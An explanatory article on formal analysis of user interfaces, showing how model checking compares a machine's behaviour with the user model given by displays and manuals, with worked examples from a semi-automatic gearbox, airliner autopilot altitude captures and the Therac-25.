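# Formally checking whether an interface gives users an adequate model of a machine

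## Why can a machine that works as designed still surprise its user?

Formal analysis of user interfaces combines computer science with human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers use it to check whether a machine's display, manual and training give users enough information to predict what the machine will do next. They draw one precise diagram of the machine's behaviour and another of the simpler account users receive, then have a computer search for places where the two differ. The method grew out of problems in airline cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers have since applied it to household appliances and cruise controls. Whether it could work for AI systems, which are produced by training and behave partly at random, is a newer and harder question.

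Michael Heymann and Asaf Degani illustrate the problem using a semi-automatic gearbox in *Formal Analysis and Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (2007). The gearbox has eight internal states on three levels: Low (low-1, low-2 and low-3), Medium (medium-1 and medium-2) and High (high-1, high-2 and high-3). The driver uses a lever to move between levels, and the machine makes other gear shifts itself. Pushing the lever up leads to Medium from low-1 or low-2, but to High from low-3. If the display shows only the level, it reads "Low" in all three states, so the driver cannot tell whether the next push will lead to Medium or High. A driver who has always got Medium may therefore get High the next time, even though the gearbox is working as designed.

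A description like this is a state machine. Its *states* are the distinct conditions the machine can be in, an *event* is anything that can move it from one state to another, and a *transition* is the move. An event that the user triggers, such as pushing the lever, is a command. A shift that the machine makes by itself and that changes the display is an observation. A shift from low-2 to low-3 while the display still reads "Low" is an internal event. The driver neither triggers nor perceives it, but it changes what the lever will do. Hidden state is anything inside the machine that affects its next move without appearing on the display. It makes the gearbox look nondeterministic to the driver, meaning that the same state and event seem to have more than one possible result, even though the gearbox's actual state determines the result of each push.

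A mode is a state, or a group of states, in which the machine follows one distinct pattern of behaviour. Judging by what the lever does, Low is two modes, although its label suggests one, because low-3 responds to an upward push differently from low-1 and low-2. The unexpected jump to High is an automation surprise, which occurs when an automated system behaves differently from what its user expects. Mode confusion is an automation surprise that arises because the machine is in a different mode from the one the user assumes. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, calls mode confusion a rich source of such surprises, because an operator who has the mode wrong may keep applying the rules of another mode.

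A similar transition occurred on an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. According to Sarter and Woods's (1993) reconstruction in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, selecting a lower altitude also put the automation into OPEN DESCENT mode if the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude the pilot had entered earlier. In this mode, the engines go to idle and the automation holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose, regardless of any altitude limits the pilot has programmed. The pilot probably did not realise how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude, and so did not expect a mode change or look for one. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Unlike the gearbox's display, the cockpit showed the active mode.

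### Machine, task, interface and user model

Heymann and Degani list four elements that have to fit together: the machine, the task the user wants to get done, the interface through which the user gives commands and sees some of what happens, and the user model. The user model is the simplified description of the machine that the interface, manual and training give the user. A particular person's beliefs about the machine are that person's mental model, which may differ from the user model because people forget, skip pages and make up their own rules.

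Whether a display is adequate depends on the user's task. The word "Low" is enough for a driver who only wants to know which level is engaged, but not for one who wants to choose the next level. In *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* (2000), Degani and Heymann therefore ask whether the displayed information about the machine lets users do their tasks reliably and successfully.

Showing users every state of the machine is not a practical remedy. Eight gears would fit on a dashboard, but a machine with thirty independent on/off settings has more than a billion states. Pilots of the aircraft that Sarter and Woods studied had at least five methods for changing altitude alone, each with its own rules. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design* (Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2000) points out that a user model has to be a simplification, if only because the designers themselves often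 do not completely understand what their automation can do. Every interface therefore hides most of the machine, and the designer's task is to work out which details it can hide. Some omissions are harmless. For predicting the effect of an upward push, low-1 and low-2 can share a label, but low-3 needs a different one.

The formal check addresses only which information the interface gives, not how it presents the information or whether the user takes it in. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit display on which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees look almost the same on it, and the pilot has to consult a separate mode indication to tell which is in force. A formal check would pass this display because all the information is there, even though a hurried pilot could easily misread it. Rushby acknowledges that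 his approach does not cover whether operators can recall the right model of the machine, or whether the job demands too much of their attention. Good presentation cannot make up for missing information either, so changing the colour or type size will not help a driver whose display shows only "Low".

### Searching every state

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a model for violations of a stated property. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) dates the method to 1981, when Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France independently wrote its founding papers. The analyst supplies a machine model, which formally describes the machine's states and the events that move it between them, and a property that should always hold. The program starts in the initial state, tries every event that can happen there, and repeats this from each new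 state it reaches until it finds no more. If it reaches a state that violates the property, it prints a counterexample, which is the sequence of events that leads there. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) describes such a check on an infusion pump, which feeds medicine into a patient's vein. The property was that the top line of the screen shows one of three particular messages exactly when the pump is delivering. The check failed because a function key in the counterexample replaces the top line with a different message while the medicine keeps flowing.

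The usual alternative is to test people in a simulator. Rushby grants that a test pilot may resemble an airline pilot more closely than a hypothetical state machine does. But each trial follows a single path, and any practical number of trials covers only a small fraction of the ways pilot and automation can interact. A model checker covers all of them, using a crude model of the pilot. Rushby says experience with computer hardware and communication protocols suggests that exploring a somewhat simplified model completely generally finds more problems than exploring the real system partially. Those systems have no human operator, so the experience applies to cockpits only by analogy, and Rushby recommends model checking as an addition to experiments with people.

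How much the analyst can simplify a model depends on what the search is for. Rushby argues that a model for finding mode confusion needs the transitions between modes but can leave out what the aircraft does within them, and that it needs to record whether the aircraft is near its target altitude but not the altitude itself. The model may even allow physically impossible sequences of events, such as arriving at an altitude before approaching it. If it never reaches a bad state, a more restricted model that allows only some of the same behaviours cannot reach one either, though the extra behaviours can cause an occasional false alarm. Leaving out something the machine does is more dangerous, because the search can then miss a real problem. Bolton and colleagues count the validity of the model among the limits of all formal verification. They also stress its size, because each on/off variable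 the analyst adds can double the number of states, until the computer runs out of memory or time. Rushby reports that the tools of around 2000 could routinely search tens of millions of states.

### From terminal diagrams to two models

People drew interfaces as state machines before they began checking them. In *On the use of transition diagrams* (1969), Parnas proposed the "terminal state" and the "terminal state transition diagram" to help specify the user interface of an interactive computer system.

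Early studies of mode error looked at fairly simple devices, such as word processors, that did nothing until the user acted. An error occurred when the user gave a command that suited one mode while the device was in another. Sarter and Woods argued that this account no longer fit cockpits. A flight management system, which can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing, changes mode on the pilot's command, but also when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. Because the mode can change without a command, a pilot can get into trouble by doing nothing.

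Sarter and Woods had twenty pilots fly a simulated mission with events chosen to test how well they kept up with the automation. During an aborted takeoff, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust, so they did not disengage it. Some of these pilots described the active settings correctly in the debriefing, which showed that they had the knowledge but had been unable to use it. Four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, but one of them said he had been trying to follow standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. About half did not know the consequences of losing the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides the final descent. Because the scenario was designed to expose gaps, these figures are better evidence that trained pilots have such gaps than of how often the gaps matter on an ordinary flight. Sarter and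 Woods attributed the problems to faulty mental models and to displays that make the automation's status hard to interpret.

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, looked for the causes in the design. In 1997 she and her colleagues published a list of six, which Rodriguez and colleagues give as ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode transitions (the machine changes mode without an explicit command), lack of appropriate feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. By the time Rushby wrote, the list had grown to about 15 items. An analyst can search for such features in a formal specification. Luettgen and Carreno describe a project that did so for a flight guidance system, looking among other things for crew inputs that the system ignores. Researchers still use categories of this kind, for instance Byrnes and Sturton (2020). They also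 still use the diagnosis behind them, and Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, trace mode confusion to inaccurate mental models.

A machine can have some of Leveson's six suspicious features without confusing its user. The semi-automatic gearbox has at least two of them, indirect transitions and missing feedback, but so does an ordinary automatic gearbox whose driver never learns which gear is engaged and never needs to. Bolton and colleagues object more generally that when a check leaves out the user, finding a violation does not establish that mode confusion will occur. Leveson's own group came to a similar view after she and Everett Palmer studied a single autopilot error in detail. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the formal specification of the software was not enough to identify errors of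 this kind, and that the analysts also needed a simple model of how the software looked to the person controlling it.

Rushby presented a way of using such a model at a workshop in Liège in June 1999, with an autopilot that fails to level off as the example. He wrote both the automation and the pilot's view of it as state machines, ran them side by side, and used a program to search for any sequence of events after which the two no longer matched. Rushby calls the second machine a "mental model", but he bases it on training materials or what experts find plausible, not on any particular pilot's beliefs, so "user model" is the better name. Others had written the user's expectations as logical formulas, which Rushby found too restrictive. A pilot who arms the autopilot to level off expects the aircraft to reach the altitude and hold it, unless the pilot cancels the instruction in the meantime.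 Exceptions like this are awkward to state in the logics that model checkers use but easy to add to a state machine as another transition.

In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) at NASA's Ames Research Center were developing their own two-model comparison, focused on what the interface and the manual supply. This approach tests a design by considering a user who has learned the manual perfectly and never misreads the display. If even that user cannot tell what the next push of the lever will do, more training in the same manual will not help.

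## How does the check find a state the user cannot predict?

Degani and Heymann published the full procedure for their two-model comparison in 2002. Their paper *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* summarises it and applies it to the gearbox. *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, 2013) builds on their work and explains how a computer carries out the search.

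### What the analyst has to assume

The procedure rests on five assumptions:

- The machine is deterministic, so in any given state an event has only one possible result.
- The machine model is available and correct.
- The analyst can express the user's task as a set of specification classes. These are groups of machine states that the user need not tell apart for the task, but must tell apart from the other groups.
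- The analyst can write down everything the user has learned about the machine as a state machine, and the user follows it without slips.
- Events happen one at a time, and it makes no difference how long anything takes.

If a machine is deterministic, at least one adequate user model always exists, because the complete machine model passes the check, even though it is impractical for users. In Heymann and Degani's gearbox model, for example, a driver who knew all 18 transitions and 4 kinds of event, and noticed every shift, could always predict the next gear. If the machine could respond in two ways to the same event in the same state, even complete knowledge would not be enough, which is one reason AI systems fit this scheme badly.

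Each of the gearbox's eight states belongs to exactly one of three specification classes, Low, Medium and High. The driver has to know which class the gearbox is in and which it is about to enter, but not whether it is in medium-1 or medium-2. For an operator who has to keep a power grid from tripping, the classes could be the states where the grid is running and those where it has tripped.

Adequacy depends on the task, so the analyst's choice of classes can decide whether a design passes. If all eight states formed a single class, even a blank display would pass. Heymann and Degani treat the machine model and the task as "given and beyond dispute", so a design that passes is adequate only for the chosen classes.

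### What reaches the user

The next step is to sort the machine's events by how much of them the user perceives. An observed event has its own signal. A masked event shares a signal with at least one other event, so the user can tell that one of them happened but not which. An unobserved event is internal and has no signal. Commands are always observed, because the user triggers them. Events that the machine triggers can be any of the three, depending on the interface.

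The gearbox's four kinds of event are an upward push of the lever, a downward push, an automatic up-shift and an automatic down-shift. The driver always knows about the two lever movements. If the display shows only the level, both automatic shifts are unobserved. If the dashboard plays the same chime for any automatic shift, the shifts are masked, because the driver hears that the gearbox has shifted but not in which direction. A different chime for each direction would make them observed.

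An interface is a mapping from the machine's events to the events in the user model. Heymann and Degani write this mapping as Π. If event *a* is observed, Π(*a*) is *a*. If *a* and *b* are masked together, Π(*a*) and Π(*b*) are the same label, such as "chime". If *a* is unobserved, Π(*a*) is the empty event, written ε. An interface can display only a consequence of an event, such as a new word on the dashboard, and not the event itself, so a shift that changes nothing the driver can see, hear or feel counts as unobserved.

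### Running the two models together

The composite model consists of the machine model and the user model running side by side. Each of its states is a pair (*q*, *p*), where *q* is the machine's state and *p* is the user model's state. It begins with the two starting states. Suppose that event *a* can now take the machine from *q* to *q′*. What happens to the pair depends on how much of *a* the user perceives:

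- **Observed.** The user model follows its own transition for *a*, from *p* to *p′*, and the pair becomes (*q′*, *p′*).
- **Masked.** The user model follows its transition for the shared label Π(*a*), and the pair becomes (*q′*, *p′*). The composite transition carries the shared label, because that is all the user perceives.
- **Unobserved.** The user model stays where it is, and the pair becomes (*q′*, *p*).

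Each state of the user model stands for one specification class. An error state is a reachable pair in which the machine is in one class and the user model is in another. Combéfis explains that this mismatch can occur when the machine enters a forbidden state while the user believes the move was allowed, or when the user believes that a harmless move was forbidden. A blocking state is a reachable pair in which the machine can make a perceptible move for which the user model has no transition. A design passes if the composite model contains no error or blocking states.

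If an unobserved event moves the machine from one class to another, the user model stays in its old state, and the result is an error state. Designers therefore need to provide some signal for every change of class.

A short program can do the whole search:

```
start ← (machine's starting state, user model's starting state)
queue ← [start]
seen  ← {start}

while queue is not empty:
    (q, p) ← remove the first pair from queue
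    if class(q) ≠ class(p):
        return "error state" and the path to (q, p)
    for each machine transition from q to q′ on an event a:
        if Π(a) = ε:
            p′ ← p
        else if p has a transition on Π(a):
            p′ ← the state that transition leads to
        else:
            return "blocking state" and the path to (q, p)
        if (q′, p′) is not in seen:
            add (q′, p′) to seen and to the end of queue

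return "no error states or blocking states"
```

The path the program returns is the counterexample. Because the program takes pairs from the front of the queue and adds new ones at the back, it examines all pairs one event away from the start before any that are two events away. Combéfis points out that this order, called breadth-first search, gives the shortest possible counterexample. Following each path to its end before trying another usually needs less memory but may return a longer path.

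No pair enters the queue twice, so the number of pairs cannot exceed the number of machine states multiplied by the number of user-model states. For the gearbox and a user model with four states, the limit is 32 pairs. Each pair has at most as many outgoing transitions as its machine state, so the gearbox's 18 transitions give the composite model at most 18 × 4 = 72. The running time is proportional to the number of pairs plus the number of transitions. User models are small by design, so in practice the feasibility of the search depends on the size of the machine model.

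### A display that shows only the level

The simplest gearbox display shows Low, Medium or High, and the user observes neither kind of automatic shift. The search starts at (low-1, Low). Automatic up-shifts then lead to (low-2, Low) and (low-3, Low). All three pairs are fine because the machine and the user model are at the same level.

The user model needs a transition for when the driver pushes the lever up from Low, but neither Medium nor High is always correct. If the manual lists Medium, a push from low-3 leads to the pair (high-1, Medium), which is an error state. If it lists High, a push from low-1 leads to (medium-1, High), also an error state. The manual could list both outcomes, as Heymann and Degani's user model for this display does. That would be accurate, but the driver still could not predict which one would occur. Every other lever movement is predictable, so only this push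 makes the display inadequate.

The push counts as a failure even though a driver who looks at the dashboard will see the word change to "High" a moment later, because the user model changes state on the command alone, before the display responds. The procedure therefore tests whether users can predict the machine's next class as well as name its present one. A design fails if it has even one reachable error state, no matter how brief or rare the mistake is.

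### A display that splits Low in two

An upward push from Low has two possible outcomes, so a natural repair is to give Low two labels. In the next design, the display shows Low-A when the gearbox is in low-1 and Low-B when it is in low-2 or low-3. The driver also perceives every automatic shift and its direction. According to the manual, an upward push from Low-A leads to Medium and one from Low-B leads to High.

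The search again begins at low-1, with the pair (low-1, Low-A). An upward push leads to (medium-1, Medium), which matches the manual. An automatic up-shift leads to (low-2, Low-B), which is also fine because both members of the pair belong to the class Low. If the driver then pushes the lever up, the machine moves to medium-1, since low-2 responds to the lever just as low-1 does, but the user model moves to High. The pair (medium-1, High) is an error state, and the counterexample consists of two events, an automatic up-shift followed by an upward push.

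The dividing line seems to be in the wrong place. Low-A could instead cover low-1 and low-2, leaving Low-B for low-3. This works if the interface gives the shift into low-3 its own signal, such as a change in the displayed word that happens only at that shift. It does not work if drivers have to rely on a signal that is the same for every up-shift. A driver in Low-A who perceived an up-shift would not know whether the gearbox had gone from low-1 to low-2, staying in Low-A, or from low-2 to low-3, entering Low-B. With that signal, the user model has to distinguish all three low states, so the correct user model for this gearbox has five states.

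Heymann and Degani conclude from such examples that designs that look right can be faulty even for very simple machines. They add that a designer who proposes and checks one interface after another may put in a lot of effort and never find a correct one, or may find a correct one that is more complicated than necessary.

### Moves that the user model leaves out or wrongly includes

A small omission from the manual is enough to create a blocking state. Suppose the manual for the Low-A and Low-B display describes the automatic up-shift from Low-A to Low-B but not the up-shift that can follow. When the pair is (low-2, Low-B), the gearbox can shift up to low-3. The driver perceives the shift, but the user model has no transition for it, so the driver has no rule for what to believe next. This is not an error state, because the driver and the machine still agree that the level is Low.

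Heymann and Degani prevent the blocking state with a self-loop, a transition from Low-B back to Low-B. The self-loop records that an up-shift can happen there without changing the driver's state in the user model. However, it does not remove the error state in this design.

In later work, the same two researchers looked separately at user-triggered changes. In a restricting state, the machine allows a user-triggered change that the user model lacks. The gearbox would have a restricting state if the manual did not mention that a downward push from High leads to Medium. In an augmenting state, the user model includes a user-triggered change that the machine will not make. A manual that described a fourth level above High would produce an augmenting state.

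These faults affect users differently. A driver whose manual omits the downward push may never try it, losing a useful function but not being surprised unless the lever moves by accident. A driver who has read about a fourth level will push the lever and find that nothing happens. A machine-triggered event missing from the user model is harder to avoid and, as Combéfis notes, can surprise users when it occurs.

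The program above cannot find augmenting states, because it tries only the moves that the machine can make. It needs a second loop that goes through the commands the user model allows at *p* and checks that the machine accepts each one at *q*. The analyst also has to decide how this loop should treat delays. A machine may ignore a command until some internal event occurs, such as the end of its warm-up. Combéfis calls a command "enabled" if the machine accepts it immediately and "possible" if the machine accepts it immediately or after internal events alone. His version of the search, which tests the stricter property of full control, compares possible commands, so a delay does not count as a fault even though the machine may seem unresponsive in the meantime.

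### What the user could work out

Searching for error states and blocking states tests one particular user model. If that model fails, the designer also needs to know whether a better manual would be enough or whether the interface itself has to change. Heymann and Degani state a condition for correct user models that makes it possible to find out. Many different sequences of machine events *s* may produce the same sequence of perceived signals *t*, namely all those for which Π(*s*) = *t*. For every *t* that the user could perceive, all the states the machine could be in after any of these event sequences must belong to the same specification class. If two of these states belong to different classes, the user cannot tell which class the machine is in.

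The condition involves only the machine, the classes and the interface, so an analyst can test it before anyone has written a manual. The analyst keeps a set of all the states the machine might be in, given what the user has perceived so far. At first, the set contains the starting state and every state the machine can reach from it through unobserved events. When a signal arrives, the analyst replaces the set with all the states its members could move to on an event with that signal, then adds any states the machine could reach from those through unobserved events. The interface is adequate if the set always stays within one class.

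The table shows this test applied to three gearbox interfaces. In each case the gearbox starts in low-1 and the driver eventually pushes the lever up.

| What the driver perceives, besides lever movements | Signals before the push | Possible states before the push | Level after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic shifts | None | low-1, low-2 or low-3 | Medium or High |
| One chime for any automatic shift | Two chimes | low-1 or low-3 | Medium or High |
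| Different chimes for up-shifts and down-shifts | One up-shift | low-2 | Medium |

With a single chime, the first sound must indicate a shift from low-1 to low-2, but the second could indicate a shift up to low-3 or back down to low-1. Even a driver who has heard and remembers every chime cannot then predict what the next push will do. With different chimes, the set of possible states never contains more than one, because the driver knows the gearbox's starting state and perceives every change.

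Different chimes give the driver the same information as the interface in the failed Low-A and Low-B design, where the driver also perceived every automatic shift and its direction. That interface therefore provides enough information. The design failed because the user model merges low-2 and low-3. A manual that told drivers to keep count of the shifts would correct the model.

No manual can correct the other two interfaces. If one of two identical gearboxes is in low-1 and the other is in low-3, and their drivers have learned the same rules and heard the same two chimes, both drivers will make the same prediction about the next push, and one of them will be wrong. Training can make drivers more cautious, for example by teaching them to be ready for High whenever they push up from Low, but they still won't know which level is coming. The designer has to show whether the gearbox is in low-3,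 signal the events from which drivers can work this out, or change the gearbox so that low-3 responds to the lever in the same way as low-1 and low-2.

Comparing two imaginary gearboxes also takes less computation than tracking sets of states. A machine with eight states has 255 non-empty sets of states, and the number roughly doubles with each state added. A program can instead run two copies of the machine model side by side, allow only moves that give the user the same signals from both, and look for a pair of states in different classes. For the gearbox, this search examines at most 8 × 8 = 64 pairs.

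A hidden event of this kind can be dangerous, as it was in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine involved in fatal accidents between 1985 and 1987. The machine could deliver an electron beam for shallow tissue or X-rays for deeper tissue, and for X-rays it had to place a device called a spreader between the beam and the patient. Combéfis describes a model of the machine by Bolton and colleagues in which switching between beam types takes eight seconds. In the accident they studied, the operator selected X-rays by mistake, went back, selected the electron beam and fired before the eight seconds had passed. The machine delivered X-rays without the spreader in place. When Bolton and colleagues searched their model for any state in which X-rays could be delivered without the spreader, the counterexample was this same sequence of key presses.

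They searched for a dangerous machine state without comparing the machine with a user model, but the accident fits the two-model scheme. After the correction, the user model is in the electron class while the beam is still in the X-ray class, and the user cannot observe the event that would end the mismatch. An operator who knew about the eight seconds could have waited, so training might have helped. But that knowledge is about time, which the basic procedure leaves out.

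### How much the user has to remember

A driver who counts chimes can predict what the next push will do only if they never lose count. The user model's current state includes this history, and the procedure assumes that the user always knows that state. In *Immediate Observability of Discrete Event Systems with Application to User-Interface Design*, Oishi, Hwang and Tomlin ask what a user can infer while remembering much less. They treat this as a question of observability, a term from control theory for whether someone can work out a system's internal state from its outputs.

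Oishi and colleagues call a system eventually observable if a finite sequence of events and displays, however long, is enough to identify its initial and current states. They call it immediately observable if the current display and either the last or the next event are enough to identify the current state. Every immediately observable system is also eventually observable, but the reverse is not true. In their view, the interface of a safety-critical system must be immediately observable to avoid misleading or confusing its user.

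A small example shows the difference between knowing a system's state immediately and working it out later. The system has four states and two events, *a* and *b*. Its display reads B in states 1 and 4, and A in states 2 and 3. If event *a* has just happened and the display reads B, the system may be in state 1 or state 4, so it is not immediately observable. In one run the next event is *b*, and in another it is *a*. In both runs, that event lets the user work out every earlier state. This helps an investigator reading a log, but it comes too late for someone who has to choose a command while the display still reads B.

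Immediate observability also means that every unobserved event must change the display. The gearbox display that shows only the level breaks this rule. Adding different chimes for up-shifts and down-shifts does not satisfy the stricter standard either. After an up-shift with the display reading "Low", the gearbox could be in low-2 or low-3, and only a driver who has kept count knows which. Oishi and colleagues apply their test to a machine model from which the analyst has already removed distinctions the user does not need, so the display does not have to show them. For the gearbox, low-2 and low-3 would remain separate.

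The most direct way to meet the standard is to display the current state of the user model, so that a driver who has lost count can read it off the dashboard. Oishi and colleagues think this is probably the best solution when the interface is physically connected to the machine. They developed their other displays, which show as few different outputs as possible and leave the user to work out the rest from the last event, for remote systems such as aircraft flying in formation, where it is important to send little information.

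## What has the check found in aircraft autopilots?

In airliners, researchers have mostly applied the check to one manoeuvre, in which the autopilot ends a climb or descent by levelling off at an altitude the pilot has selected. Pilots call this capturing the altitude. An aircraft that fails to capture the altitude may enter airspace that air traffic control has assigned to another aircraft.

### Changing the altitude during a capture

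Degani and Heymann studied the autopilot of a modern airliner. The pilot turns a knob to enter a target altitude, which appears in a window on the control panel, and then chooses a mode for reaching it. In Vertical Speed mode, the aircraft climbs at a rate the pilot sets. Close to the target, the autopilot switches by itself to Capture mode, flies a curve that flattens out, and then holds the altitude.

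The height at which this switch happens depends mainly on how fast the aircraft is climbing. In Degani and colleagues' formula, capture begins when the remaining height equals *v*² / (2*ng*), where *v* is the rate of climb, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *n* is the acceleration of the levelling-off manoeuvre as a multiple of *g*. If *n* stays the same, an aircraft climbing twice as fast starts its capture four times as far below the target. The altitude at which capture starts therefore varies between climbs, and the pilot does not know it in advance.

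Degani and colleagues built their machine model from a long series of simulator flights, with engineering help from the manufacturer. They took the user model from the manufacturer's training manuals. The user's task was to know at every moment whether the aircraft would eventually level off at the altitude in the window, so the states fell into two specification classes, those in which it would and those in which it would not.

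The problem occurs when a controller issues a new altitude during a capture and the pilot enters it. The autopilot compares the new altitude with the altitude at which the capture began, even though the aircraft has since climbed higher. In an example from Rushby (2001), *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, an aircraft climbing to 27,000 feet enters Capture mode at 25,000 and has reached 26,000 when the pilot turns the knob. The table compares what happens next with predictions from the manual and from what Rushby calls a "folk model", his guess at what pilots might come to believe from ordinary flights. In the folk model, an aircraft in Capture mode always goes to the altitude in the window.

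| New altitude (feet) | What the aircraft does | Prediction from the manual | Prediction from the folk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,500 | Climbs and levels off there | Climbs and levels off there | Climbs and levels off there |
| 26,500 | Climbs and levels off there | Climbs and levels off there | Climbs and levels off there |
| 25,500 | Descends and levels off there | Climbs without limit | Descends and levels off there |
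| 24,500 | Climbs without limit | Climbs without limit | Descends and levels off there |

According to the manual, any change of altitude during a capture returns the autopilot to Vertical Speed mode. In that mode, the aircraft does not level off at an altitude it is flying away from. A pilot who has learned this will expect both of the lower settings to cancel the capture, but only the 24,500 setting does.

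In the composite model, the fault appears as one action with two possible results. Turning the knob to an altitude above the capture-start altitude and turning it to one below are different events in the machine model, but the difference is masked from the pilot, so both events share one label. From Capture mode, that label can lead either to a state in which the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude or to one in which it will climb indefinitely. The composite model has a second such ambiguity, involving the wheel that sets the vertical speed.

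Degani and colleagues also describe a trap that the formal comparison does not flag. In another climbing mode, Change Level, the pilot can turn the knob to any altitude and the aircraft will go there. After the autopilot automatically switches from Change Level to Capture, turning the knob puts it into Vertical Speed mode and may cancel the capture. The manual correctly describes this mode change, but a pilot who has just been using Change Level may not expect it.

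Explaining the capture-start altitude in the manual would not be enough, because no display shows it. A pilot could watch for the switch to Capture and read the altimeter at that instant, but the reading changes immediately and the cockpit keeps no record of it. Rushby considers this method feasible only in theory. A pilot with perfect attention and memory could still predict the autopilot, so the verdict against the interface depends on a judgement, which seems sound, about how much can reasonably be asked of pilots. The interface would certainly fail Oishi and colleagues' stricter standard of immediate observability.

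Degani and Heymann propose showing either the altitude at which the capture starts, which would leave the pilot to do the comparison, or whether a capture will take place. Rushby suggests showing the latter with a light beside the altitude window. He also suggests changing the autopilot so that it switches to Change Level mode when the pilot turns the knob during a capture. From that mode, it always goes to the selected altitude.

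### What a matching incident proves

Degani and colleagues searched NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a database of reports that pilots submit in return for some anonymity and legal protection. They found several in which a crew using this autopilot had changed the altitude during a capture. In one, from June 1989, the crew were climbing to 27,000 feet and had reached 26,500 when the controller told them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot was already in Capture mode. The first officer entered 24,000, which cancelled the capture, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. There was no altitude warning, and the climb was too gentle for either pilot to notice. They had reached 28,500 feet, 4,500 feet above their assigned altitude, when the controller asked for their altitude and the captain immediately started down. At 300 feet per minute, the climb from 26,500 feet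 would have taken more than six minutes.

The report is good evidence for the machine model, because it confirms that the autopilot in service cancels a capture in this way and that a trained crew can miss it. It is much weaker evidence about the user model. According to the manual, a change to 24,000 feet leads to a climb without limit, which is what happened. A crew that had followed the manual would not have been surprised, so the incident fits the folk model instead. Rushby points out that the manual's errors are all of the opposite kind, in which pilots who rely on it may get a capture they did not expect.

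Rushby chose the folk model because it leads to this surprise, so the model's fit with the event does not show that the crew believed it. They may have had no expectation and not checked. Pilots' understanding also varies widely between events. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots about five events, and the share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86%.

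Rushby tested both models with Murφ, a search program from Stanford University. He reduced altitude to eleven levels, and the program searched a few hundred states in a fraction of a second. It found a mismatch with the folk model and, after he changed a couple of lines, one with the manual. He acknowledges that the first counterexample was much shorter than the 1989 incident. He got one that resembled the incident by switching off two of the pilot's possible actions and narrowing the condition being tested. That is a fair way to illustrate a known problem, but the program did not find the incident without his guidance.

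Rushby then asked whether a compromise between the two models could avoid both kinds of surprise. None can, because the autopilot's response depends on a number the pilot does not have. The crew also called the behaviour a design flaw, and wanted the manufacturer to prevent the aircraft from climbing above its last assigned altitude after the pilot has selected a lower one. Rushby agrees that the design is flawed, but thinks this change would stop the overshoot without making the autopilot any easier to understand.

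We cannot estimate how often such things happen from a handful of voluntary reports. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites broader figures. A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attributed 184 incidents in the same database to problems with mode awareness. In an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, published in 1999, 73% said they had selected a wrong mode by accident, and 61% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. These figures cover all kinds of mode problems, most of which may have nothing to do with missing information.

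### Killing the capture on the MD-88

Rushby's example at the Liège workshop began with a surprise that researchers had already observed. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and Everett Palmer of NASA reported on a case in which one crew overshot its altitude.

On this autopilot, the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, for instance by holding a vertical speed or an airspeed. A separate setting, which the pilot can arm, determines whether the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. When the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot disarms this setting and changes to a pitch mode called altitude capture. Only the pitch mode will now make the aircraft level off, so if the pilot selects a different one, the autopilot will not stop the climb at the selected altitude.

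The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet and received permission to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000, which armed altitude capture, and began climbing at about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to the mode that holds airspeed. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, he adjusted the vertical speed wheel, which put the autopilot into vertical speed mode. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He stopped the climb himself, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet as a voice warning sounded.

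Altitude capture had in fact armed, and the display had changed correctly when the autopilot disarmed it. The window that had read ALT went blank, and the pitch window changed to ALT CAP. According to *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a slide that breaks the episode into steps, the pilot wanted a gentler level-off and looked at the mode display before reaching for the wheel. The mode changed while he was reaching, which left him a tenth of a second, too little time for anyone to read and act on the new display.

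Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode (vertical speed, airspeed, altitude hold or altitude capture) and whether the capture is armed. The user model has a single variable, which is true when the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. Pressing the capture button toggles this variable, and reaching the altitude makes it false. Getting close to the altitude doesn't change it, because a pilot has no obvious need to know about the altitude capture mode.

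One condition ties the two models together:

*pilot expects a capture* = (*capture is armed* or *pitch mode is altitude capture*)

The two sides must be either both true or both false in every state. Rushby gave the models and this condition to Murφ, which found a counterexample in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a capture? |
|---|---|---|---|
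| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft gets close to the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

The condition still holds in the third row, because the pitch mode alone is enough to stop the climb. It fails in the fourth row, where the pilot expects the aircraft to level off but the autopilot will keep climbing.

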